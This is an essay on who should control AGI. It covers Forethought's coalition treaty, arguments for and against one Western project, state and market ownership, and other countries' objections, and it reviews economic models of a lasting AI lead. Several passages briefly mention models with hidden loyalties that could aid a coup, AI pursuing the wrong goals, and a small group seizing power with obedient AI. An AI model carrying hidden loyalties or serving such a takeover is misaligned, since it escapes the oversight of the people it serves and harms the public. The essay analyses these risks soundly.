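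The physical safeguards may matter more than the votes. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member could use kill switches. If the engineering worked, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and nobody could reassemble them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These measures would make it hard for the US to seize the project right after AGI arrived. They would do less to stop the US from using its voting majority or building new data centres that nobody else could switch off.

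The treaty is meant to be temporary, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. Intelsat moved from interim to permanent terms, and American dominance declined as it did. But satellites never gave the United States the power to ignore its partners, and a country that believed AGI was about to give it that power would have little reason to negotiate it away.

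### The bloc and everyone else

The nine founding countries have about 760 million people, or 9% of humanity, while the United States alone has 4%. Forethought calls the arrangement "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but defends it as perhaps the only feasible alternative to a single nation making every decision.

A non-member country would be in good standing if it had not attacked members or trained a model using more than a set amount of computing power without permission. It would get restricted access to the project's AI, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that rejected these terms would lose all AI-related trade. If AI did most of the world's work, that would be close to a general embargo, so few governments could refuse.

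Acceptance alone would give a country like Nigeria little influence. Half of the reserved 10% would be divided equally among countries and half by population. If every country qualified, Nigeria would receive about 0.2% of the equity, far below the 1% of investment needed for a seat on the board. Like any country, it could buy more. Even China could join as an investor, and Forethought left Taiwan out of the founding group partly to make that easier. The plan therefore allows non-democracies to join the organisation but not to found or dominate it.

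For these countries, the coalition would replace one state's dominion with a bloc's. They might still be better off, since the Netherlands or Japan could object to an abuse that an American project would commit unopposed. But if Beijing held 52% under the same treaty and eight governments friendly to it shared 15%, Washington would hardly accept an invitation to buy a minority stake, even with a written promise to respect its sovereignty. Bostrom (2025) points out in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that the Soviet Union, rather than settle for Intelsat, built a rival network, Intersputnik, with other socialist countries.

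Persuading Washington to sign is also a problem. Forethought argues that the United States would benefit because the plan would let it "entrench its dominance in AI" while allies supplied money, talent and chips. Allies could also apply pressure by withholding chipmaking machines or starting their own project, an "Airbus for AGI". Forethought concedes that many such threats look unlikely now, though fear of an imminent intelligence explosion could change that. Without such pressure, Washington would be most willing to join the version of the plan that limits it least.

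### One project or several

A coalition still puts the technology in a single organisation. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024; updated March 2025), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson doubt that this is wise. They focus mainly on the United States, where centralising would mean merging the AGI labs or shutting down all but the leading one.

Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would help less than it first appears, even though it would end the race between American companies. Teams inside one project can still race each other, and regulation could slow the companies without a merger. Competition also gives labs a reason to publish safety research and look for faults in one another's models.

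Merging the American labs could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. Pooling their chips might lengthen the US lead and leave more time for a pause. But bureaucracy could cancel out the gain, and China might respond by merging its own labs or blockading Taiwan, the main source of advanced chips. A government that had justified the merger as necessary to beat China would also find a pause hard to explain.

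Aschenbrenner thought only something like a government project could make Chinese theft of the model weights unlikely. Hadshar and Davidson agree that a single project would have fewer systems to defend and better access to government help. But they think it would also be a more valuable target, so China would try harder to steal from it, and perhaps sooner. They therefore expect merging the labs to protect the weights better against weaker thieves than against China. They see no reason in principle why the government couldn't protect several labs, though they admit they aren't security experts.

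They are most confident that a merger would concentrate power. It would bring the technology closer to a single president and remove the rival experts best placed to notice a model's hidden loyalties, which could help someone stage a coup. It would also leave the rest of the world with worse AI, because competing companies have to sell good models quickly and at a fair price, while a monopoly can keep its best ones for itself. A business in Lagos or São Paulo might notice this effect first. A central project could license its models to many sellers, but the officials who adopted that policy could later cancel it, whereas a company that stops selling loses its customers to a rival.

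Hadshar and Davidson call the overall answer "very unclear", but their best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, because they have seen no plan that would make an extremely powerful project obey its own checks and balances. That objection applies to Forethought's coalition too. Their conclusion also depends on how they rank the dangers. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong goals below 10%, lower than many people in the field do. Someone who feared that outcome more than dictatorship could accept most of their analysis and still choose one project.

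They also reject the claim that a single project is inevitable. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, a second developer could enter the market, split the revenue and still make money. To stop the leading developer from pulling too far ahead, a government could make it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best model. As a compromise, a central body could do only the initial training and safety testing, then pass its models to private companies to adapt and sell.

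### Objections to government control

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, would reject even that compromise. His June 2026 paper, *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, treats full state ownership as "hard" nationalisation and equity stakes or profit-sharing partnerships as "soft" nationalisation. He argues that both assume AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. Thierer sees markets as a way of discovering which ideas work, and he argues that officials would make worse choices about which companies to support and which technical approaches to pursue. He would deal with AI's harms through broad taxes and general regulation.

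This argument is good for most technologies but weaker against Aschenbrenner, who would accept some lost innovation to keep a weapon out of Chinese hands. Thierer also says government control of information technology has endangered free speech. David Sacks had the same concern when he attacked Senator Sanders's plan for a 50% public stake.

Sanders's proposal for government equity was meant to let the government use the public's shares to block decisions that would harm Americans. Sacks, the former AI czar, feared what officials would do with that power (Ma, 2026). He predicted that a government AI would "curate reality", and that it could rewrite history, watch Americans on a mass scale and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. He thought beating China in the AI race would not be a real victory if the United States ended up with a similar system of social control. Neither man had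 evidence about how a government would use such shares, and Sacks's predictions describe an extreme case.

### Selling shares to the world

Bostrom proposes spreading control through the stock market. In his "open global investment" model, one or more companies develop AGI and sell shares to people and governments around the world, including rivals of the host country. A single country might own up to 20%. The host government regulates the companies but promises not to nationalise them. To make the promise harder to break, the companies could place data centres abroad and give groups of foreign governments the ability to shut them down. Rich and influential investors in many countries would also have a personal reason to defend the companies' property rights.

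Bostrom's main argument against nationalisation is that it would exclude the 95.8% of humanity who don't live in the United States. He measures the result with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone owns the same amount, to 1, when one person owns everything. If Americans shared a project equally and everyone else had nothing, the coefficient would be 1 minus 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide ownership of shares. Both figures show extreme inequality, though his model is slightly less unequal. By the same formula, a nine-country coalition whose citizens had equal stakes would score about 0.91, but the draft treaty is far less equal than that.

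Owning shares also does not guarantee much say in decisions. In Bostrom's illustrative example, ordinary shares carry one vote each, while a special class, which could go to founders, carries 1,000. If the founders' special shares made up 1% of all shares and the public held the rest as ordinary shares, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have little influence in any case, but argues that a national project would give them even less, and that governments or charities could buy shares for them.

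The host government would keep a great deal of power. It could ban a product or stop its sale abroad, and Bostrom thinks it might do so for military reasons. A foreign investor could then collect dividends from a model that her own country was not allowed to use. Bostrom thinks rivals such as China might build their own AGI anyway, and hopes only that owning shares would make them less desperate. His proposal could start without a treaty, and in mid-2025 he thought the existing system already came close to it. Since then, the American debate has moved towards public stakes and emergency orders, which would make a promise of non-interference harder to believe.

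### Several companies, one government

Dividing AGI among companies creates two serious problems. A thief needs to break into only the worst-defended lab, so strict security at the others may achieve little. A company that stops to test a dangerous model also risks losing its lead to one that doesn't. Bostrom takes these problems seriously enough to stay neutral on whether there should be one AGI company or many. Regulation could ease both, but only if officials could inspect every lab and halt its work, which would give them much of the control that competition was supposed to deny them.

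All the American labs also answer to the same government. The June export order went to Anthropic alone, but Washington could have sent it to every lab in the country. According to Fortune, the Cato Institute estimates that the Trump administration already holds stakes in roughly 20 private companies. China's labs compete for customers too, but the Communist Party can still direct them.

Competition can even weaken a company's resistance, because a government that one lab refuses can buy from another. Still, Anthropic could sue the Pentagon because it was a separate company with its own money and lawyers, and a department of a state-run project could not have done that. For people abroad, competition between countries offers more protection than competition within one. A bank in Nairobi that lost access to an American model could switch to a Chinese one, and if it had downloaded the weights,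 nobody could easily take them away. The bank would lose the option to switch if either superpower gained a decisive lead, or if a coalition of democracies made itself the only builder of AGI.

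## The case against any one state's AGI, as other countries make it

Most governments have no frontier lab to nationalise, and the coalition that Forethought proposes would have only nine founders. The rest can sign declarations, set up their own organisations and argue their case at the UN, and they did a lot of this in 2026. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at that year's General Assembly, up from three in 2017.

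These leaders mostly talk about AI in general, not about nationalised AGI. They fear that their banks, hospitals and armies will come to depend on a technology that one or two foreign countries can withdraw. A government takeover of the labs would increase that risk, since foreigners would lose what influence they have as customers.

### China's objection to an American monopoly

China's premier, Li Qiang, warned in July 2025 that monopoly and restrictions could turn AI into an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, as Parwaz Radio reported in *China’s Premier takes aim at AI ‘Monopoly’ as US effort quickens*. On the same day, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). The plan called on countries to respect national sovereignty, treat the UN as the main channel for governing AI, remove barriers to technology and help poorer states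 develop AI suited to their own conditions. It also called for more varied training data, to preserve "the diversity of the AI ecosystem and human civilization".

China would benefit from these principles itself. Li admitted that a shortage of chips was a major bottleneck, and the barriers that hurt China most are American limits on selling it advanced chips. Beijing describes those limits, and the controls on model weights, as an attempt to maintain technological hegemony, according to *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*.

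Xi Jinping made the case himself a year later at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where he said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, 2026). He opposed putting one country's security above that of others and said AI should not erode countries' cultures. To prevent a "new historical injustice", he offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and promised 30 countries the use of an AI weather-warning system. Divided among about 130 developing countries, the training places would come to about eight per country per year, which is welcome but won't make any of them independent.

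The day before the speech, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. They included Russia, Belarus, Cuba, Brazil, ten African states and twelve Asian states, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). EconoTimes's *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that the organisation had 38 founding members by November and that China was the first to approve the agreement. The organisation operates outside the UN system, Caixin Global (2026) noted, although Beijing had earlier insisted on the UN as the main channel. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Fortune (2026) that it could be viewed as China's answer to Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain partnership.

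China may want the dominance it objects to in others. In the forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, published by DigiChina, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China argued that the popularity of Chinese open models gives Beijing a rare chance to "cultivate global dependency on the Chinese stack". This dependency would be milder than reliance on a model that runs only on American servers, because users would keep the weights they had downloaded, but Beijing could stop the release of newer ones. Another contributor, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, cited media reports that China might restrict access to its open models. If it did, a country that had built its public services on them would be left with an ageing copy.

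Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, tested Xi's promise to respect other cultures against Taiwan, which is building a language model on its own government data, its minority languages and the traditional Chinese characters that the mainland has largely replaced. Costigan found it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that effort. Xi also made no commitment about what China would do with AGI if it developed it first. His principles would rule out a Chinese monopoly as much as an American one, but so far he has applied them only to a race in which China is behind.

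### Middle powers and the fear of dependence

Diplomats call countries such as Canada, Germany and Australia middle powers because they are rich and influential but can't match a superpower. In January Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, described what these countries fear in *Davos 2026*, a widely quoted speech to the World Economic Forum. He said great powers had begun to use tariffs, finance and supply chains as weapons, so that economic integration could become "the source of your subordination". He argued that a middle power negotiating alone with a hegemon has to accept what it is offered, which he called "the performance of sovereignty while accepting subordination". He wanted middle powers to share the cost of becoming less dependent. He also said Canada was working with other democracies on AI so that they would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers", meaning superpowers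 and giant cloud companies.

The American export order in June illustrated Carney's argument because it cut off Canadians, who are close allies, as well as Chinese users. Carney also asked middle powers to judge allies and rivals by the same standard, shortly after concluding a strategic partnership with Beijing. Working with both superpowers spreads the risk, but a country that depends on both has to stay on good terms with both governments.

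His argument also counts against Forethought's draft treaty, which would make Canada a founder but leave most decisions to the US government. A Canadian government might reasonably sign anyway, because it would have less influence over a purely American project.

On 21 September leaders and ministers from 20 countries, together with the president of the European Commission, issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published. The countries represented included Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, but not the United States or China. The signatories wanted mandatory testing, with independent evaluators, before companies deploy their models, and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crossed agreed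 capability thresholds.

The next day President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Anthony Aguirre (2026) in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for much stricter controls. Trump's refusal is also an appeal to sovereignty, since he doesn't want foreigners deciding what Americans may build. Carney could say the same about Canada. The difference is that American decisions about AI affect Canadians far more than the reverse.

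Middle powers have some leverage as customers. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the Prime Minister of Canada published on 9 November, commits its signatories to advanced AI that is "widely available to all". France's president, Emmanuel Macron, has since argued that companies should have to accept the declaration's principles before selling in the signatories' markets. This could sway a company that needs European revenue, but it might not sway a government building AGI for military reasons.

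The other option is for countries to build their own AI infrastructure. In 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", computing centres large enough to train frontier models in Europe. Owning these centres would protect Europeans if a foreign company switched off its service. It would do less to reduce Europe's dependence on American companies for chips, since they design most of the ones inside, although the Dutch machines that make advanced chips give Europe some leverage.

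#### A treaty without the superpowers

Some researchers think middle powers should try to stop anyone from building superintelligence, because countries that can't win the race would otherwise have to pick a superpower and hope it respects their independence after it wins. They have drafted an agreement that would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware to outsiders and refuse to import their AI services. If a country continued dangerous research, members would impose sanctions, then isolate it economically, and in extreme cases claim a right of self-defence.

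The European Union and India together would roughly meet both thresholds, but the politics would be much harder. India has joined Pax Silica, and Washington could offer each member a separate deal or threaten it with separate tariffs, as Carney warned great powers do. The drafters accept that the agreement works best early, before a superpower is confident enough of victory to endure years of sanctions.

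The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would put the United States and China in charge from the start. This would make it easier to enforce, but if it worked, Brazil's and Indonesia's safety from superintelligence would depend on an agreement between the two governments they were worried about.

### The United Nations and small states

At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a common framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and help for countries that can't afford to carry them out. The next day he told the Security Council that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives every country a voice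 (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). The first dialogue took place in July, and 111 of the countries present had never taken part in a discussion on AI before.

Guterres called AI "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", allAfrica reported in *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He meant mainly a transfer from states to a small number of companies and individuals. Nationalisation would return power to a government, but it would do nothing about his other concern, that the capacity to turn AI into a weapon is concentrated in two countries and a few companies. In July he complained that an experiment is being run on the world's societies "without a plan and without consent", according to the UN's record of his speech, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety,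 Human Rights*. If Congress voted to nationalise the labs, there would be a plan, but only Americans would have consented to it.

An interviewer asked Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a frontier lab's models in an emergency, for instance if an AI agent hacked a Barbadian bank. She said that this had to be a condition of the sale. A kill switch would protect Barbados from a dangerous model, but the country would still need a guarantee of supply or a copy of the weights in case it lost access to a useful one, as foreign customers did in June.

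Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and the UN can't force a superpower to accept his framework, since the United States and China both have a veto in the Security Council. Even if they agreed to common tests, a state-run AGI project could pass them all and still give foreigners no say in how it used the technology. The strongest argument for the UN, which Guterres himself makes, is that it is the only body in which the whole world is represented. A government with a seat there may not speak for its people, but no AI lab or alliance comes closer to representing everyone.

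### AI and colonialism

A group of scholars, many of them from former colonies, see AI as continuing relations of power that have outlasted formal colonial rule. Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac set out this position in *Decolonial AI* (2020), when Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind. They call these relations coloniality, a term they take from Latin American thinkers such as the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano. Their examples include low-paid workers in poorer countries who label data for rich companies, and Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that tested its methods in Nigerian and Kenyan elections before using them in the West. They also object that rich countries write most of the rules for AI. They want the people whom AI affects to help design it, and they want engineers in rich countries to learn from the rest of the world as well as teach it.

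In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), the Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argues that Western technology companies now use persuasion to gain some of the control that colonial powers took by force. The companies offer to connect people or solve social problems, and African countries end up with imported systems that fit local life badly and crowd out local products. In *Data Grab* (2024), Ulises Mejias, who grew up in Mexico, and Nick Couldry compare the collection of personal data to the colonial seizure of land. They describe both the United States and China as centres of this data colonialism.

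The best evidence that imported assumptions can fail comes from India, where an AI system that is fair by American standards could still be unfair. Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed 36 researchers and activists for *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021) and found that the usual Western methods for making AI fair overlooked caste and assumed that data represented people reliably. In many Indian households several people share a phone, so a record that seems to describe one woman may describe her whole family.

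Language is another concern. According to allAfrica's account of the Barbados summit, AI models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in a range of languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. In New Zealand, the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media recorded hundreds of hours of Māori speech to build its own speech recognition. It refused to give outside companies the data because it wanted Māori people to decide how technology would use their language.

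The comparison with colonialism has limits. Colonial armies killed people and took their land, while hundreds of millions of people use chatbots because they find them helpful. A farmer who gets good advice in Hausa may care little where the model came from. Most of this work also concerns private companies, so applying it to nationalised AGI requires showing that the same objections hold when a state is in control. The East India Company offers a precedent. It ruled much of India for profit until 1858, when the British government took over its powers, and India did not gain independence for another 89 years.

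### What the public thinks

Governments and scholars may not speak for ordinary people, and polls show more mixed opinions. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) reports how far adults in 25 countries trust each power to regulate AI effectively. The sample outside the United States was 28,333 people. The table gives the median across countries.

| Power | Trust it to regulate AI | Do not trust it |
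|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

More people distrusted each superpower than trusted it, which supports the objection to leaving AI with either of them. The European Union's rating benefits from the inclusion of nine member countries in the survey, and its median in the other countries was 48%. However, majorities in India, Israel, Kenya and Nigeria trusted the United States, according to The Media Line's *Global Survey Shows Wide Gaps in Public Trust Toward AI Regulation*. Critics of AI colonialism often discuss Kenya and Nigeria.

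Opinion may have shifted since. In *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (2026), Pew Research Center reports that more people across three dozen countries had confidence in Xi than in Trump. Interviewers asked about the two countries in general, not their AI, and finished in May, before the export order.

A June 2026 poll by the London consultancy Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, not including China, which country was ahead in AI capability and innovation. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that clear majorities in 11 countries chose China, but the national figures in Futurism fall short of majorities. China led the United States by 44% to 26% in Britain, 40% to 27% in Canada and 49% to 36% in Mexico. People trusted models from their own country most, then Japanese models, then American ones, while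 Chinese models divided opinion. Many respondents, like their governments, wanted domestic models, although few of their countries can yet build a frontier model.

None of these polls measured whether people would accept one foreign state controlling AGI. A Kenyan can trust American regulators to keep a chatbot safe and still not want the US government to decide what Kenyan schools teach.

### When repressive governments appeal to sovereignty

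Several of the governments that object to foreign control of AI treat their own citizens harshly. Belarus, Cuba and Russia belong to the Shanghai organisation. Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, which have all jailed critics of the government, joined the September call. When these governments ask for respect for their sovereignty, they may partly want the freedom to censor. A foreign model might be a Belarusian student's best source on the protests of 2020, even if an official in Minsk calls it interference. Democracies also restrict access to information, and India has cut off the internet in parts of its territory more often than almost any other country.

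China's conduct at home weakens its defence of cultural diversity. Xi said in Shanghai that AI should leave each country's culture intact, but his government has cut back schooling in Tibetan, Uyghur and Mongolian and requires chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". An international order that protected only states would give Tibetans no more say over AI than they have now.

Bad government in one country doesn't give another the right to rule it. Ghana became a one-party state in 1964, seven years after independence, and hardly anyone thinks this entitled Britain to take it back. Philosophers disagree about exactly what makes foreign rule wrong, but on most accounts the claim to self-government belongs to a people, and their rulers can't forfeit it by governing badly.

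If the claim belongs to a country's people, that also limits what their rulers can demand in its name. Belarusians have good reason to object if Washington or Beijing decides how AI will run their courts and schools, but that objection doesn't entitle their president to stop them from using the same AI to learn about his police. Outsiders can help Belarusians get around censorship by offering models they are free to use or ignore. If a superpower took over their institutions to end the censorship, Belarusians would have another ruler they couldn't vote out.

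## Whether an AI lead can become lasting economic dominance

If the first country to build AGI stayed ahead for only a year or two, other countries could tolerate depending on it until they had their own models. The objections to one state's AGI are far more serious if the lead lasts, and most serious if it grows. The lead could grow without a threat or an attack if the leading economy expanded faster than the others. Leads in earlier technologies often shrank. Japan, South Korea and then China grew faster than the United States for decades because they could adopt what richer countries had already invented. Anyone who expects AGI to be different has to explain why copying would no longer narrow the gap.

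### How one economy could outgrow the rest

Tom Davidson, who together with Rose Hadshar argued against a single Western AGI project, offers an explanation he calls speculative in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He begins with ordinary growth, in which countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, and if both keep doubling every 30 years, that ratio will be the same a century from now. When every country grows at the same steady rate, however high, their shares of the world economy stay fixed.

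AGI could end this pattern by letting an economy turn its output into workers. A country that gets richer today can buy more machines, but it can't manufacture more engineers. With AGI and good robots it could, and the new workers would produce more output, which would be used to make still more workers. Davidson thinks this loop would make the growth rate keep rising. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

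He illustrates the idea with Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is an economy's starting size, t is the number of years and k is a constant. An economy's growth rate is then k times its current size, so an economy twice as large grows at twice the rate. Suppose k is 0.01, the leader starts at size 2 and the follower starts at size 1.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share | Leader's growth rate |
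|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 67% | 2% a year |
| 20 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 73% | 3.3% a year |
| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 86% | 10% a year |
| 49 | 100 | 2.0 | 98% | 100% a year |

The follower never gets poorer, and its economy nearly doubles in 49 years, but it ends up with 2% of the total. The danger would be hard to see for most of that time, because the leader's share rises by only six percentage points in the first 20 years.

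The equation gives the leader infinite output in year 50, so it can't describe a real economy forever. Energy, materials and the limits of technology would eventually slow growth. For one country to end up with nearly everything, its output would have to be doubling every couple of years before growth slowed. Davidson thinks growth could become far faster than that before reaching its limit, with output doubling in a matter of weeks.

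### Trade, supply chains and copying

Small countries buy machines from large ones and read their research, so a country's own size doesn't determine how fast it grows. The example leaves this out, but Davidson accepts it and applies the equation to trading blocs instead. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If the countries that produce the rest traded freely among themselves, they would form the larger economy and outgrow the United States. Suppose the example had two more followers of size 1, and all three followers traded as one economy of size 3. After 30 years they would have an output of 30 and the former leader an output of 5, so its share would have fallen from 40% to 14%.

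A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can leave the rest behind. Davidson thinks an AI lead could lift the United States above half. Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The American share can't itself rise eightfold, because it starts at 25%, so the comparison works only if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rises eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3. China could also pass half, especially if superintelligence requires a huge industrial build-out. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

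But no country makes everything it needs. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. A leader that suddenly stopped trading would have to work out for itself how to make those machines. Davidson supposes that such a break might cut every country's output to a third. He replies that an economy doubling every year would make up the loss in less than two years, and that a leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to leave in order to bargain for terms that kept it ahead. His reply works only once growth is that fast. Before then, a government proposing the break would be asking its country to accept a slump much deeper than the Great Depression, in return for an advantage that most economists don't believe in.

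Davidson takes technology diffusion more seriously. This is the spread of an invention through trade, copying, staff movement or theft. Followers can copy discoveries that the leader has to make for itself. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made the model easier to reproduce, because it included a graph showing how performance rose with the computing power used to answer a question. Foreign customers can also train their own models on the answers they buy, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to learn how it works.

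Davidson also gives a reason to expect more diffusion after AGI. The United States would have abundant machine intelligence, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are elsewhere. American AI companies could earn the most by selling advice to foreign manufacturers, for example on how German companies could build robots in their existing factories. The robots would then be in Germany, where they could build the next generation. If several American companies competed for the business, the German manufacturers might keep most of the profit. The outcome would be very different if American companies bought the factories, or told their AIs not to help foreigners copy anything. Davidson leaves both possibilities open.

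A bloc that outgrows the rest of the world also sets a precedent that some of its members could use against the others. If 100 people have equal shares of the economy, and 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this has a reason not to join. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a national government could stop part of its own country from breaking away. This should be less reassuring for Canada and Japan than for Americans. If AI raised the American share of the bloc's output above half, the United States could outgrow its allies in the same way, and only its goodwill would prevent it.

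Even a huge lead might not last for ever, because others would catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology. Davidson thinks the leader could make its advantage permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of those resources, or whether others would stand by while it tried.

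### What state control would change

The growth argument therefore depends on a deliberate and lasting effort to block diffusion, and competing companies have little reason to make one. Each would gain from selling AI services and robots abroad, even if the sales helped foreign economies keep up. A government can forbid those sales, which would make its country poorer in the short run but could increase the country's share of the future world economy. Nationalisation would make this easier, because a central project could decline to export its best AI.

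The June export order had a similar effect without nationalisation, but Washington lifted it after 18 days. For the US to outgrow the rest of the world, the government would have to keep such restrictions in place for years and extend them to the robots, machines and medicines that AI helped to invent. American AI companies would lose much of their revenue, and Chinese competitors might take their foreign customers. The White House currently wants to achieve dominance by exporting technology rather than withholding it.

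Davidson doubts that the United States is coordinated enough to do this, and thinks many Americans would object to impoverishing other democracies and themselves for the sake of dominance. He considers two exceptions more likely. The United States and its allies might extend today's export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian countries, or a small group might seize power, use obedient AI to run the government and pursue dominance for its own sake.

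China's government could order its labs to stop selling abroad with less resistance from courts and shareholders. But Chinese labs give away the weights of many of their best models, and Beijing would need to end that practice before the labs took the lead.

A single company might try the same thing. It would be easier to coordinate than a country, but it would struggle to acquire enough factories and machines. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, so a company that started with $1 trillion would need to double its capital nine times to overtake everyone else. If it had nine months before competitors matched its AI, it would need to double its capital every month. Davidson expected a doubling to take about a year soon after AGI, though he later said that rapid improvement in software could make the company's success more plausible. A state that took over such a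 company would have the same unity of command and would start with far more land, energy and capital.

### RAND's model of a widening lead

In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the American research organisation RAND, studies the same question without requiring the leader to have half of the world economy. He uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a regime in which an early AI lead keeps widening through economic feedback, so the follower can't restore the balance in time. He doesn't claim that the leader could then force the follower to obey.

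His model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Once the initial head start has faded, and if hardware is plentiful, two equations describe the contest:

change in quality gap = λx × quality gap + β × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = ρ × quality gap + λz × deployment gap

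The most important number is λx, the technology feedback. If it is negative, the quality gap shrinks by itself as the follower copies the leader. At −0.14, half the gap disappears in about five years. If λx is positive, better AI helps the leader pull further ahead, as in an intelligence explosion. β measures how much the leader learns from using AI widely, and ρ measures how much better AI increases its use. λz is always negative in the simulations because other countries gradually adopt AI too.

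A lead can widen even when λx is negative, provided that β × ρ is larger than λx × λz. If λx and λz are both −0.2, their product is 0.04. The lead then fades if β and ρ are both 0.1 (a product of 0.01), but grows if both are 0.3 (a product of 0.09). Sytsma calls this a development flywheel. Money can have a similar effect when hardware is scarce, because the richer bloc buys more chips, uses more AI, learns more from it and becomes richer still.

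Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years. He varied the head start from three months to two years and let investment respond either quickly or slowly, with 500 simulations for each of the eight combinations.

| Outcome after 20 years | Share of simulations, lowest to highest combination |
|---|---|
| The lead tends to fade | 20–24% |
| The lead tends to widen but stays below a hundredfold income gap | 16–38% |
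| The income gap reaches a hundredfold | 39–62% |

In the middle row's simulations, the leader is only about 30% richer on average. To go from equality to a hundredfold gap in two decades, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. If it then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, that spending would be ten times the follower's entire output every year. A longer head start made a hundredfold gap more common, but had little effect on how often the lead faded.

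These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the range Sytsma chose for λx. He drew it uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of his simulations assumed from the start that AI progress reinforces the leader's advantage. He derived the lower limit from research on how quickly technical knowledge loses its value. For the upper limit, he supposed that automated research would make software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress would matter and that the leader would keep a quarter of the gain, then rounded the result down from 0.53. He took the software estimates partly from Davidson's work, so the two arguments are not fully independent.

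This choice strongly affects the result. Of the 2,024 simulations that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λx, meaning that progress was self-reinforcing. About 2,500 of the 4,000 draws should have had a positive λx, so about 78% of those reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the rest. Someone who accepted the rest of the model but gave self-reinforcing progress only a 10% chance would expect a hundredfold gap about 13% of the time, instead of about half the time.

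#### Whether the follower can still respond

Sytsma then let the follower respond once the leader was five times richer. The stronger response restricted the leader's access to chips, supply chains and new infrastructure. The weaker one limited how widely other countries adopted the leader's AI, for instance through technical standards and purchasing rules.

| Response at a fivefold gap | Hundredfold gap avoided, with self-reinforcing progress | Hundredfold gap avoided, without it |
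|---|---|---|
| Strong restrictions on chips and infrastructure | 12% | 93% |
| Medium restrictions on chips and infrastructure | 6% | 68% |
| Strong limits on use in other countries | 1% | 19% |

When progress was self-reinforcing, even the strongest response usually delayed the outcome by only about a year. Acting earlier helped, but strong restrictions still prevented a hundredfold gap only about a quarter of the time. The results in the right-hand column are more encouraging, though they come from only about 80 simulations. Sytsma also tests only what such restrictions would achieve, not whether a follower with a fifth of the leader's income could impose them. Unlike the Netherlands, most countries have nothing the leader needs.

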